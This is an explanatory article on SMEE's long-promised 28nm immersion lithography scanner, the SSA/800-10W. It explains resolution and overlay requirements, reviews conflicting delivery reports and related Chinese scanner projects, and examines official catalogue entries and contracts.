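# SMEE's SSA/800-10W: China's promised 28nm immersion lithography scanner and the doubts about it

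## What is the SSA/800-10W, and what must a 28nm immersion scanner do?

The SSA/800-10W is a lithography machine that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a state-backed Chinese toolmaker, has promised since about 2020. Lithography machines print a chip's patterns onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. SMEE intends it for 28nm-class chips, which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC brought into volume production around 2012. It would be SMEE's first immersion scanner, a machine that holds a film of water between its lens and the wafer to print finer detail. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for these scanners.

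SMEE has published no specifications for the SSA/800-10W, and the reported delivery dates have passed. TechInsights' *SMEE's 193nm Immersion Tool*, an analysts' note, describes the machine as long awaited and "said to be 28nm capable", and outsiders can say little more with confidence. In *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, Raaijmakers (2026), the founder of a Dutch trade magazine, noted in July that the machine did not yet appear in the product overview on SMEE's website. However, ASML and its customers have been publishing the requirements for any such machine for twenty years.

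Shanghai Electric Group founded SMEE in 2002, the year lithography entered China's national high-technology research plan, the 863 Program. Platonov and Zheng (2021), in *Deep Dive*, describe SMEE as an integrator that designs the machine, while other Chinese firms and institutes make the laser, the optics and the moving stages. A later state programme, the 02 Special Project, obliged those suppliers to offer SMEE their most advanced products exclusively. The arrangement also makes SMEE's progress depend on theirs. By 2021, its laser supplier had delivered a 40-watt light source, while the ASML machine then in use for 28nm chips had a 60-watt one. At the time, one of SMEE's optics suppliers did not expect to finish a plant for immersion optics until September 2023.

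American export controls have since narrowed the alternatives. The US Commerce Department put SMEE on its Entity List, effective 16 December 2022, because it had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022). Anyone selling SMEE an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which officials refuse by default.

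The most advanced front-end machines SMEE offered in 2021 were the SSA600 series, for processes of 90nm and coarser. *New 0.75 NA ArF scanning lithographic tool*, a 2011 paper by SMEE engineers Duan, Cheng and colleagues, describes the prototype. It has an argon fluoride (ArF) laser, which emits deep ultraviolet light at 193nm, and a lens with a maximum numerical aperture (NA) of 0.75. NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The SSA600 is a dry machine, with air under the lens. An immersion scanner uses the same 193nm light, so the advance SMEE promised lies in the lens, the water beneath it and the precision of the moving parts.

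### How finely a scanner can print

A scanner shines light through a mask that carries the pattern of one layer of a chip. A lens shrinks the image, usually by a factor of four, and projects it onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. The mask and the wafer move in step while a slit of light sweeps across them, printing one field of at most 26 by 33mm. The machine then moves to the next field and repeats the sweep until it has covered the wafer. Before exposing a wafer, the machine must locate it precisely. Raaijmakers (2021) describes how a modern ASML machine does this with two wafer stages. While the wafer is on one stage, sensors map its height and locate alignment marks left by earlier layers. The stages then swap places, and the machine exposes the measured wafer while it measures the next.

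The smallest pattern such a machine can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, so roughly the width of a line. The factor k1 stands for everything else, such as the angle of the illumination, the design of the mask and the quality of the resist. Engineers can lower it, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. Fine lines on the mask split the light into several beams, and the lens has to collect at least two of them to reproduce the pattern. The beams spread wider as the lines get finer, and at k1 = 0.25 the second beam only just enters the lens, even with the best possible illumination. Below that, a single exposure can't print the pattern.

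Three lenses, all with 193nm light, show what the formula means in practice.

| Lens | Wavelength / NA | k1 in use | Half-pitch | Floor at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE SSA600, dry, NA 0.75 | 257nm | 0.35 | about 90nm | 64nm |
| ASML XT:1460K, dry, NA 0.93 | 208nm | 0.31 | about 65nm | 52nm |
| ASML NXT:1980Di, immersion, NA 1.35 | 143nm | 0.27 | about 38nm | 36nm |

The k1 for the SSA600 assumes that its half-pitch is 90nm, the name of its process class. The dry case is close to the best that air allows. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1460K* page gives a standard resolution of 65nm, and 57nm with polarised light, which means a k1 of 0.27. The immersion figures come from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* page. In *Litho World & Commerce*, Graphien, a pseudonymous writer with decades in the chip industry, also treats 0.27 and 38nm as the working limit.

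The third row is possible because water fills the gap between the lens and the wafer. NA is the sine of the half-angle of the light cone multiplied by the refractive index of the material in that gap. Air has an index of 1, so a dry lens can never reach an NA of 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, which raises that limit to about 1.44. Water alone does not improve resolution, though. ASML's first prototype immersion scanner used a lens of NA 0.75, the same as the SSA600's, and the gain was in depth of focus. Finer resolution came later, with much larger lenses built for water.

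A 28nm chip needs an immersion scanner to print its first metal layer in a single exposure. The name "28nm" is only a label for a generation, and no lens in the table could print lines that fine in one exposure. In a typical 28nm process, the wires of the first metal layer repeat about every 90nm and the transistor gates about every 110nm, so the half-pitches are about 45nm and 55nm. The best dry lens has a single-exposure limit of 52nm, which rules it out for the metal layer and leaves hardly any margin for the gates. An immersion lens of NA 1.35 prints the 45nm wires at a k1 of 0.31, which is about as difficult as printing 65nm on the dry machine.

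By the same arithmetic, the SSA/800-10W, whose specifications are unpublished, needs a lens with an NA of at least 1.07 in principle to print a half-pitch of 45nm in one exposure, and about 1.16 at the k1 that the best factories manage. If SMEE's customers cannot work at so low a k1, the required NA rises towards 1.35. The machine could therefore be a real immersion scanner and still fall short of 28nm.

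### From 28nm to 7nm with the same kind of machine

TSMC reached this limit one generation later. Its 20nm process had a metal pitch of 64nm, a half-pitch of 32nm, and *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane* (James, 2023) records that the critical layers needed double patterning. This is a form of multiple patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser steps. The simplest version splits the lines between two masks. The factory exposes and etches every second line, then coats the wafer again and puts the remaining lines in the gaps. Another version exposes the wafer once, grows a thin film on both sides of each printed line and uses the films as the new lines, which doubles the number of lines.

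Neither trick needs a better lens. At 7nm, according to Graphien, a handful of critical layers took three to four passes through an immersion scanner, the most that anyone had attempted. *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016) presented a machine for this purpose with the familiar optical resolution of 38nm. A scanner for an old generation of chips attracts so much attention because, if SMEE could build one of full quality, it would have the type of machine that can also make 7nm chips.

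Extra passes are expensive because they take more scanner time per wafer and add more chances to spoil it. *MIIT Overhypes Lithography Breakthrough* (Cheung, 2024) cites a 2022 report that only 15% of the 7nm chips made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, worked, and that they cost nearly ten times as much as TSMC's.

### Overlay, on one machine and between machines

A chip has dozens of layers, and each must line up with the one below. Overlay is the error in that alignment. If a wire is a few nanometres off the contact beneath it, the two touch over a smaller area, which raises the resistance and makes the chip run slower and hotter. If it is further off, the chip doesn't work. Overlay is different from resolution, and a machine with an overlay of 8nm does not print 8nm features. Cheung found Chinese and foreign media confusing the two.

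Manufacturers quote two overlay figures. Dedicated chuck overlay is measured with both layers exposed on the same wafer stage (the chuck is the part that clamps the wafer). Each stage and lens has its own small distortions, which largely cancel here because they are the same for both layers. Matched-machine overlay is measured with the two layers exposed on different scanners, so the distortions no longer cancel. The NXT:1980Di achieves 1.6nm on one chuck and 2.5nm between machines; for an older model, ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* page gives 2.5nm and 4.5nm.

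An ordinary factory sends each wafer to whichever scanner is free, so the second figure is the one that matters there. Governments use the first, better figure in their export rules. Bits&Chips (2023) reported thresholds of 2.4nm in the American rule and 1.5nm in the Dutch one. A factory can get closer to the better figure by keeping a wafer on one machine for its critical layers. It can also measure more marks, run the scanner more slowly, or strip and reprint a badly printed layer. All of this reduces capacity. In Graphien's example, a factory that reprints 30% of its layers needs 30% more scanners.

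Multiple patterning tightens the overlay requirement because an error between exposures changes the gaps between lines. When a layer is printed in one exposure, a shift moves all the lines together and the gaps stay the same. If a second exposure adds another set of lines between the first, a shift in that set narrows the gap on one side of each line and widens it on the other. With lines and gaps of 32nm, as in TSMC's 20nm process, a 5nm shift in the second exposure makes the gaps alternate between 27nm and 37nm. Ghaida and Gupta (2010) make the general point in *Within-Layer Overlay Impact for Design in Metal Double Patterning* that overlay error between the two steps becomes variation in feature size.

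The industry's planning figures of the time allowed an overlay error between layers of about 20% of the feature size, but a line-width error of only about 7%. For the 45nm wires of a 28nm process, printed in one exposure, the overlay allowance is 9nm. For 32nm wires printed in two exposures, the error between the exposures has to fit within a line-width allowance of 2.2nm, which it shares with every other cause of uneven lines. The NXT:1980Di's overlay error of 2.5nm between machines exceeds that allowance, and its 1.6nm on one chuck leaves little room for the other causes. Practice has ended up close to the planning figures, though they were not strict limits. Semiconductor Engineering quotes Jan Mulkens, an ASML fellow, as putting overlay on the actual chips of leading customers at 2 to 2.5nm.

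So a Chinese immersion scanner with mediocre overlay could still be useful at 28nm, but it would be much less useful for making 7nm chips, the reason people are following it.

### What the water does

The water under the lens is a small puddle with no walls, held in place in large part by surface tension while the wafer moves quickly back and forth below. In *Contact line Dynamics in Immersion Lithography*, ASML engineers Riepen, ten Kate and Donders (2015) describe how fast scanning deforms the edge of the puddle. The edge can break up and leave droplets on the wafer where the water retreats, and it can trap bubbles where the water advances.

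Bubbles and droplets both ruin patterns. A bubble obstructs the light, and *Non-lensing defects and defect reduction for 193i* (Wei, 2008) cites a simulation in which one only 80nm across completely blocks the gap between two 100nm lines. A droplet draws out the acid that exposure has just created in the resist, so the top of the resist doesn't dissolve as it should and neighbouring lines swell until they nearly touch. Water also picks up flakes from the edge of the wafer and particles from the stage and drops them elsewhere, sometimes on the next wafer.

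Faster scanning makes the droplet problem worse, so the wafer's surface must repel water strongly. Engineers measure this repellence as the angle of the water at the retreating edge of the puddle, which has to be about 70 degrees at full scanning speed. In measurements that Wei reports, raising the angle from 55 to 70 degrees cut the number of defects from 250 to 50. The simplest remedy is to scan more slowly. In one early comparison, ASML's prototype immersion scanner scanned wafers at 50mm a second, while the dry scanner ran at 320mm a second.

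The first wafers that research institutes exposed on those prototypes had more than 30,000 defects each, according to Raaijmakers. On a 300mm wafer, that is about 40 defects per square centimetre, the area of a modest chip. No chip would have worked, even if the pattern between the defects had been perfect. By early 2008, an optimised process had reduced the count to about 50 per wafer, or one for every fourteen such chips. If every defect were fatal, ten layers of this quality would still ruin half the chips.

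It took ASML years to get there, with help from resist makers and chipmakers. One of its remedies was a curtain of carbon dioxide gas around the water. ASML patented many of the solutions, and as Raaijmakers points out, later engineers can learn from those patents. Chinese engineers therefore start further ahead than ASML did. But the patents do not cover the thousands of adjustments to resist, coating, rinse and stage speed that a factory makes once it has the machine, and nobody can make those on a prototype that exposes a few wafers a day.

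A good image from a new scanner is therefore weak evidence that it is ready for production. Engineers can slow the stage until the droplets vanish, keep both layers on one chuck and choose the best wafer. A factory needs the same result at about 100 wafers an hour, Raaijmakers's estimate of the commercial minimum, which leaves 36 seconds for each wafer of some 80 fields. It also needs the new machine to match the ASML scanners that expose the other layers. Raaijmakers cites this need to match as one reason Nikon never took much of ASML's market, despite having cheaper equipment that was at least as capable.

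## Which delivery dates were announced, and was any machine delivered?

No delivery of an SSA/800-10W has been confirmed. Press reports gave two dates, 2021–2022 and the end of 2023, and both passed without a machine appearing in public. In December 2023, a state-backed company announced that SMEE had developed the machine, then removed the claim. Since 2025, most of the news about Chinese immersion scanners has concerned two other Shanghai companies, Yuliangsheng and Aishengna, which have reportedly taken over some of SMEE's work and engineers. Very little of this news comes from SMEE, and much of it comes from one or two anonymous sources.

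### The dates given in 2020 and 2023

SMEE announced in June 2020 that it would deliver the machine between 2021 and 2022, according to *Breakthrough in China's Domestic DUV Equipment to 8nm?* (2024) by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. TrendForce was relaying a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. A June 2020 news story also attributes the plan to SMEE, but secondhand and without naming a speaker.

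One of SMEE's optics suppliers did not expect to finish its immersion plant until after those dates. SMEE could perhaps have built a single prototype without that plant, but regular deliveries by 2022 would have been difficult.

Rumours that the machine was nearly complete returned in May 2023, and in the autumn a new delivery date appeared: the end of that year. Shilov wrote in *China's First 28nm Lithography Tool to Be Delivered This Year*, on the website Tom's Hardware, that SMEE had "reiterated" its plan to deliver by then. Shilov's source was the news site TechWire Asia, which cited the Chinese newspaper Securities Daily, which cited an unnamed source. The machine would go either to SMIC or to a research institute, and a chipmaker would then need time to fit it into its production. In December, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company claims chipmaking tool breakthrough* stated that SMEE had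 said in October that it would introduce the machine by the end of the year. If this refers to the same report, Tom's Hardware was presenting an unnamed source's claim as a company statement within two months.

### The December 2023 post

That December, Zhangjiang Group, a state-backed company in Shanghai, wrote on the messaging service WeChat that SMEE had developed a 28nm lithography machine. Zhangjiang Group controls SMEE's fourth-largest shareholder, so it may well have known something about SMEE's work, but it did not speak for SMEE. Its shares rose 8%, according to Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg. The claim then disappeared.

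Sources disagree on what happened to SMEE's post. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that SMEE had edited it, and TrendForce gave the new wording, in which SMEE is only "committed to developing advanced lithography machines". In 2024, however, TrendForce wrote of a deleted post, and TechInsights wrote that WeChat comments about the machine "were purged". The edit is better documented, because the replacement text survives. All three accounts could be true if SMEE edited its post first and deleted it later, and if the "comments" were other people's.

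Later accounts have become even less accurate. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* attributed the deleted claim to state media and the machine's announcement to SMEE. Neither attribution matches what Zhangjiang Group did.

Zhangjiang Group may have boasted too early. It had a financial interest in SMEE, the deadline was only weeks away, and the new wording fits a machine still under development. But the claim may also have been true, and somebody may have wanted it hidden. TechInsights suggested that the machine's 28nm capability "may be why its mention was so quickly censored". The United States had put SMEE on its Entity List a year earlier, and news of a working scanner could have prompted tighter controls on any foreign parts inside it. Chinese companies had also just revealed a larger advance without announcing the process behind it. In September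 2023, TechInsights first reported that a new Huawei phone contained a 7nm chip made by SMIC.

The removal is almost no help in deciding which explanation is right, since the company would have removed the claim in either case. It would also have removed it if SMEE had a prototype that worked in its own laboratory but that no factory could use. Zhangjiang Group could honestly have called such a machine "successfully developed".

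Later events are better evidence. If SMEE had had a scanner ready for customers at the end of 2023, SMIC would have had strong reason to test it soon. The first such trial to become public began in 2025 and used another company's scanner. It therefore seems more likely that SMEE boasted early or had an unready prototype than that it had a finished product, although SMIC could have tested one in secret.

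### Conflicting reports of delivery

Even if the WeChat post was accurate, it does not show that a machine reached any customer's factory. Tom's Hardware stated in August 2026 that nobody had ever deployed the SSA/800. A month earlier, the trade magazine Bits&Chips had suggested that systems may have gone to SMIC and to research institutes. Both could be true, because SMEE could have delivered a machine for testing that no factory ever used in production. But the magazine's suggestion is only a supposition, and it may be based on the original plan, since Shilov had named SMIC and a research institute as the planned machine's destinations in 2023.

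Production use of the SSA/800-10W is less plausible than a quiet trial. The scanner that SMIC began testing in 2025 is due to join a production line from 2027, at least fifteen months after testing began. If an SSA/800-10W had arrived at the end of 2023 and followed the same schedule, it could have been in production by spring 2025. But TrendForce's *China's Lithography Push* (January 2026), drawing on the Chinese financial news site STCN, described SMEE as still developing a 28nm immersion model.

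The machine was also missing from SMEE's product list in September 2024 and July 2026, but this is weaker evidence against a delivery than it seems. A reader commenting on the December 2023 Tom's Hardware article pointed out that China has only a handful of chipmakers, which would hear about a new scanner from sales staff. The reader also noted that SMIC had removed its 14nm process from its website, although it could certainly make such chips.

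Much bolder claims circulated in 2026. In May, a member of the Sino Defence Forum, an English-language discussion board, posted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* a report that SMEE had delivered a first batch of SSA800 machines. According to the report, experts from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had accepted the machine in July 2025, and SMEE had announced full-scale production in January 2026. The machine supposedly exposed 150 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.3 to 2.5nm. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reported that the first machine was at SMIC and mentioned a target of 50 to 200 machines a year.

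None of this is reliable. The report on the forum cites only unspecified "reports". Its overlay figure would put SMEE level with ASML's NXT:1980Di, but KOCPC gives a different figure, 1.9nm. A target of 200 machines a year would exceed the roughly 130 immersion scanners that ASML ships. Both accounts also claim a yield of more than 90%. Yield is the share of chips that work after a whole production line has made them, in dozens of layers on many machines, so the figure is not evidence about the scanner unless the chip and the line are named.

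The forum report also claimed that SMEE had shown the machine in public for the first time in March 2026, at the Shanghai trade fair SEMICON China. Another member, european_guy, objected that SMEE had displayed a mock-up it brings every year, and asked why specifications for such an important machine were arriving through "reports".

An SMEE employee at the fair told a Korean newspaper that SMEE was already mass-producing the machine and selling it to customers, according to excerpts posted elsewhere in the thread. The employee mentioned an argon fluoride laser and two wafer stages, but not immersion. SMEE's dry SSA600 has the same kind of laser, so the employee may have been talking about sales of a dry machine. The employee also said the machine covers "100 to 10 nanometres", which some forum members took as a hint of immersion. Others replied that this could refer to the less critical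 layers of a 10nm chip, which a coarser machine can print.

In *'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부*, an article for the Korean news agency Newspim, Bae (2026) reports that SMEE presented the SSA800 series at the fair as a machine still in development. That is hard to reconcile with full-scale production since January.

### Yuliangsheng's scanner at SMIC

The scanner in the best-documented trial of a Chinese immersion machine is attributed to Yuliangsheng, not SMEE. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC had begun testing it. Yuliangsheng is a Shanghai start-up founded in 2022, and its shareholders include SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker. According to van Gerven's summary of the report, *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (2025), the scanner supports 28nm chips and might reach 7nm with multiple patterning. Most of its parts are Chinese, but some come from abroad.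 Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines to factories for testing by late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but there is no official confirmation.

This machine may nevertheless draw on SMEE's work. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet ICRANK, reported in January 2026 that SMEE was splitting up its business. SMEE had started preparing for a stock market listing in 2017 but gave up in October 2024. In February 2025, it spun off its packaging equipment business into a company called AMIES. SMEE also reportedly transferred its front-end lithography business, which makes the machines that print the chips themselves, to Yuliangsheng.

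SMEE kept its research on next-generation scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5nm to print finer patterns. This fits a December 2025 investigation by Reuters, which described SMEE's role in China's EUV programme as integrating the system.

If ICRANK is right, the immersion project may have moved to Yuliangsheng, and SMEE may never deliver an SSA/800-10W under its own name. But the transfer cannot have been complete, because SMEE won a government contract for a coarser front-end scanner in December 2025, and TrendForce's article also describes SMEE as turning to front-end machines after the spin-off. TrendForce gives no date for the transfer, so it is unclear whether SMEE's engineers could have contributed to the scanner that SMIC began testing in 2025.

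### Aishengna and the five machines planned for 2026

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. The American news outlet cited two people familiar with the matter and did not name the company. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The first customers were to be SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), with deliveries in 2026. ASML's shares fell 8% on the news.

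Reuters soon identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a report The Straits Times published as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). An unnamed source told Reuters that Aishengna was leading production and had taken in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that its machine still needed testing. Neither the companies involved nor the three customers responded to Reuters. The evidence linking SMEE's engineers to the new scanners therefore comes mainly from this one source.

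Company records show that Aishengna was established in August 2023, four months before the WeChat post, with a registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Its two shareholders, both state-owned, are Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust. SMEE also has its roots in Shanghai Electric. Corporate and recruitment records list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. A sentence in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) reads as though SMEE and Yuliangsheng were the shareholders, but Reuters did not report that.

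Tom's Hardware reported in August that the first machines are for validation on production lines, not for volume output. It blamed delays at suppliers for the low number of machines and reported that many critical parts still came from Japan. In July, it had written that nobody knew what Japanese equipment, if any, the machines contained.

The list of customers is weak evidence of the scanner's quality. Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. CXMT also has no access to EUV machines, so its newest memory chips need many passes through immersion scanners, and even a mediocre extra scanner would help.

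On 30 July, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), published by the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, stated that Aishengna had already delivered its first five systems. A day earlier, The Straits Times had described the deliveries as expected during 2026. The DIGITIMES claim is probably wrong. Five machines was the plan for the whole year, and only three days had passed since The Information reported that manufacturing had begun. About three hours after the first DIGITIMES story, Li's *China's DUV shock* (2026), in the same newspaper, said only that Aishengna was "reportedly coordinating limited production".

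In August, Tom's Hardware and the trade site All About Industries still described the deliveries as planned rather than completed. All About Industries also mentioned Chinese media reports that Yuliangsheng would deliver six machines by the end of 2026. DIGITIMES most likely mistook the year's plan for a completed delivery, though it may have counted earlier test machines. By early December, no confirmed delivery of an Aishengna scanner was publicly known, nor were any results from wafers printed on one.

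It is also unknown whether Aishengna's scanner descends from the SSA/800-10W. The engineers from SMEE and the reported transfer of SMEE's front-end business to Yuliangsheng make this plausible. But All About Industries credits the underlying technology to Yuliangsheng, and engineers who change employers do not necessarily bring a design with them. Bae describes Aishengna less as a manufacturer than as a state platform that pools the work of toolmakers and research institutes. If so, its scanner could combine parts of SMEE's and Yuliangsheng's designs. And if SMEE was still developing the SSA800 series in March 2026, China may have two separate immersion projects. Aishengna has not shown its scanner in public or released overlay or throughput figures, so outsiders cannot compare it with the SSA/800-10W.

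## What do official documents show about Chinese scanners?

The scanner specifications in official Chinese documents fit dry machines, not the SSA/800-10W. The best-known document is a catalogue that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued in September 2024. News reports misread one entry as a machine that could make 8nm chips, but its figures match a dry scanner that prints lines of about 65nm. A government contract in 2025 and an SMEE exhibition in 2026 also concerned dry scanners.

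### What a listing in the catalogue means

The MIIT catalogue lists domestic equipment that the ministry wants Chinese buyers to adopt, from machine tools and ships to medical scanners and farm machinery such as seed drills. *《目录》修订原则* (2026), an annex to the call for the catalogue's next revision, limits entries to Chinese equipment that is a significant technical breakthrough within the country, uses the maker's own intellectual property and has only just entered the market. Every entry is therefore a "breakthrough" by definition.

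Buyers tend to distrust such products. *关于进一步完善首台（套）重大技术装备首批次新材料保险补偿政策的意见* (2024), a policy paper by MIIT, the finance ministry and the financial regulator, presents insurance as the remedy. The maker insures the machine, and the state refunds up to 80% of the premium.

A catalogue entry shows that the ministry considered a type of machine worth promoting, but it does not certify any particular machine. To get the subsidy, a maker has to apply separately, and a July 2026 notice from Shanghai's industry commission, the 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), sets out the proof required. An approved laboratory or the customer must confirm that the machine meets every figure in the entry. The maker also needs at least a letter of intent from an end user, and it must produce a delivery certificate with the customer's seal to collect the money. Companies that submit false papers lose access to the ministry's projects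 for three years. These documents for an immersion scanner would be strong evidence that it had been delivered and met the listed figures.

The 2024 edition lists no immersion scanner, but that does not prove none existed. The proposal form for the 2026 revision includes questions about who makes the equipment in China and whether the ministry may publish the item. If the ministry also asked for permission to publish in 2024, SMEE had good reason to refuse, since it was already on the US Entity List. A few headings in the 2024 edition, such as solar power units, are empty. The ministry may have withheld entries there or had none to list.

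The office in charge of the catalogue, the 国家重大技术装备办公室 (2026), asked for proposals for a new edition by 20 April 2026. In July, the Shanghai notice still based that year's subsidy on the 2024 edition.

### The two scanners listed in 2024

One of the two scanners in the 2024 edition uses krypton fluoride (KrF) light of 248nm and the other ArF light of 193nm. The ministry names no maker for either. The table compares them with an ArF scanner from an earlier edition and with two dry ASML machines, whose figures come from Cheung.

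| Scanner | Light | Resolution | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue, earlier edition | ArF | 90nm | 15nm, on a single machine |
| Catalogue, 2024 | KrF | 110nm or better | 25nm or better |
| Catalogue, 2024 | ArF | 65nm or better | 8nm or better |
| ASML XT:1450, 2006 | ArF | 57nm | 7nm |
| ASML XT:1460K, 2015 | ArF | 65nm | under 5nm |

The 8nm overlay figure made the headlines. TrendForce wrote that the ArF machine could make "chips of 8 nanometers and below", and gave its wavelength as 248nm, which is the other entry's wavelength. People in China also confused overlay with chip size. Later that month, a newspaper article, 海峡都市报's *国产光刻机“套刻≤8nm”意味着什么* (2024), corrected those who were talking about an "8nm lithography machine". It quoted Wang Ruchen, an industry observer, who expected the scanner to serve mainly older generations of chips and not phone processors.

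Resolution is a bigger obstacle than overlay to using this machine for 28nm chips. The industry's planning figure for overlay is a fifth of the feature size, so an overlay of 8nm is good enough for features of 40nm and up, including the 45nm wires of a 28nm chip. But a scanner with a resolution of 65nm cannot print those wires in one exposure. If the factory split them between two exposures, the error between the exposures would have to stay within about 3nm, and 8nm would be far too much.

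The ministry's catalogue lists etching, deposition and resist-coating machines for processes of "28nm or better", but gives no process generation for either scanner. Going by the catalogue, a factory could buy much of a 28nm production line, but not the scanner for its finest layers.

### Why 65nm points to a dry machine

ASML's best dry scanner has a standard resolution of 65nm, while its immersion scanners reach 38nm. A Chinese brokerage note, *国产 ArF 光刻机首台套突破，解读设备工艺参数* (2024), drew the same distinction and matched the listed machine to the dry XT:1460K. The ministry is unlikely to have set the limit at 65nm if it had a 38nm machine in mind. However, an immersion scanner would also satisfy the entry, because the figures are limits, and its maker could apply for the subsidy, because the Shanghai notice accepts equipment that exceeds the listed figures.

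A scanner's resolution figure, however, depends on the k1 used to calculate it. According to Graphien, American officials assumed a k1 of 0.35 in their export rule of October 2022, which gave ASML's 38nm immersion scanners a calculated resolution of 50nm, so they fell outside the rule's 45nm limit. At the same k1, which SMEE's SSA600 also seems to use, a resolution of 65nm would require an NA of 1.04 and therefore an immersion lens.

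So the listed machine could conceivably be a modest immersion scanner. Even then, a lens with an NA of 1.04 would have a physical limit of 46nm, slightly too coarse to print the 45nm wires. Either way, the published figures don't describe the 28nm machine that SMEE promised.

The ArF scanner in the earlier edition had a resolution of 90nm, the same class as the SSA600, so the step to 65nm suggests a considerably larger lens. TrendForce considered the listing symbolically significant, as it came while the Netherlands was widening its restrictions on ASML's exports. Industry insiders in the newspaper article thought such machines could cover most civilian, industrial and military needs apart from phones, if factories could use them in volume. The brokerage note went further and concluded from the listing that both scanners were ready for the market, but an entry without a maker, a model or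 a test result is not enough to show that.

### Is China 18 years behind on dry scanners?

Cheung, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, compared the ArF entry with ASML's XT:1450. ASML had achieved a resolution of 57nm and an overlay of 7nm in 2006, so Cheung put China 18 years behind on overlay. If the figures are accurate, the lag is probably slightly longer, because the ArF entry's 8nm overlay is worse than ASML's 7nm.

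However, the comparison sets a limit in a subsidy catalogue against the specification of a product, and a machine that meets "8nm or better" may be much better than 8nm. The ministry also does not say whether it means overlay on a single machine or between machines. The earlier edition specified a single machine, but the 2024 edition dropped those words. Graphien estimates that the error between machines is nearly twice as large, so the listed 8nm could mean almost 16nm between machines or, if it is already the figure between machines, little more than 4nm on one. Cheung does not specify the kind of overlay for ASML's 7nm either.

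The 18-year gap also applies only to dry scanners. ASML was already developing immersion machines in 2006, so the XT:1450 was not its most advanced technology. The age of a comparable ASML product is a poor guide to how long China will need to catch up, because ASML's patents give Chinese engineers a head start.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) is more precise about overlay. The rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, restricts immersion scanners by their dedicated chuck overlay. Graphien, who calls this single-machine overlay, gives two bands, one below 1.5nm and the other from 1.5 to 2.4nm. The rule also has a resolution threshold of 45nm, now calculated with a k1 of 0.25. For one new category of equipment, it sets a "de minimis" level of 0%, so any controlled American content can bring a foreign machine under US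 control.

The ArF scanner in the Chinese catalogue falls far short of these thresholds. Its overlay limit is more than three times the looser American figure, and the best dry lens has a resolution of 52nm by the American formula. Graphien reads the 2023 rule as still letting Chinese factories buy ASML's NXT:1965Ci, an immersion scanner that was better than the best machine their government was promoting a year later.

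### The SSC800/10 contract

In December 2025, China's Ministry of Science and Technology announced that it had awarded SMEE a contract worth about 110 million yuan (roughly $16 million) for a scanner called the SSC800/10. Some reports described the scanner as capable of 28nm, but TrendForce's *China's SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push* (2025) relayed a correction by the Chinese outlet ICsmart, which had found that it was a KrF machine with a resolution of 110nm. Another outlet, MyDrivers, gave an overlay of 15nm and believed the machine was dry.

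The similar names, SSC800/10 and SSA/800-10W, probably contributed to the mistake. SMEE appears to use the third letter for the light source. The SSA600 has an ArF laser, the SSC800 a KrF laser, and the SSB800 an i-line source, whose 365nm light prints coarser features. The "800" seems to denote a shared platform. If so, the SSA/800-10W may build on stages and sensors that SMEE already uses in its dry scanners, though it would need a different lens, a water system and much tighter overlay.

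The ministry awarded the contract without competing bids. Chinese rules usually allow this only if a single supplier holds irreplaceable technology or a public service requires it. The price was also well above the millions or low tens of millions of yuan common in lithography tenders. Both facts suggest that the project mattered to the government, but neither shows that the machine can print finer features. The buyer was a ministry, so the contract also doesn't show that a commercial chipmaker chose the scanner.

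The contract offers a check on Cheung's estimate. The catalogue sets an overlay limit of 25nm for a KrF scanner, and SMEE's machine reportedly achieves 15nm. If the ArF scanner beat its own limit by the same proportion, its overlay would be 4.8nm, about the level of the XT:1460K, which ASML released in 2015. China's lag in 2024 would then have been nine years, not 18. This is only an illustration, since the SSC800/10 is a different machine and may be newer than the catalogue entry. But Cheung's estimate deserves little weight if one unpublished figure can halve it.

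### SMEE's exhibition in November 2026

SMEE itself gave more detail at the China International Import Expo, held in Shanghai from 5 to 10 November 2026, where it exhibited transparent cutaway models of the SSC800 and SSB800. According to *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, SMEE claimed that more than 90% of the key components were domestic and that the machines were in volume production. It also said that several were running at leading Chinese logic and memory factories, where they had processed more than ten million wafers in total and were available over 92% of the time.

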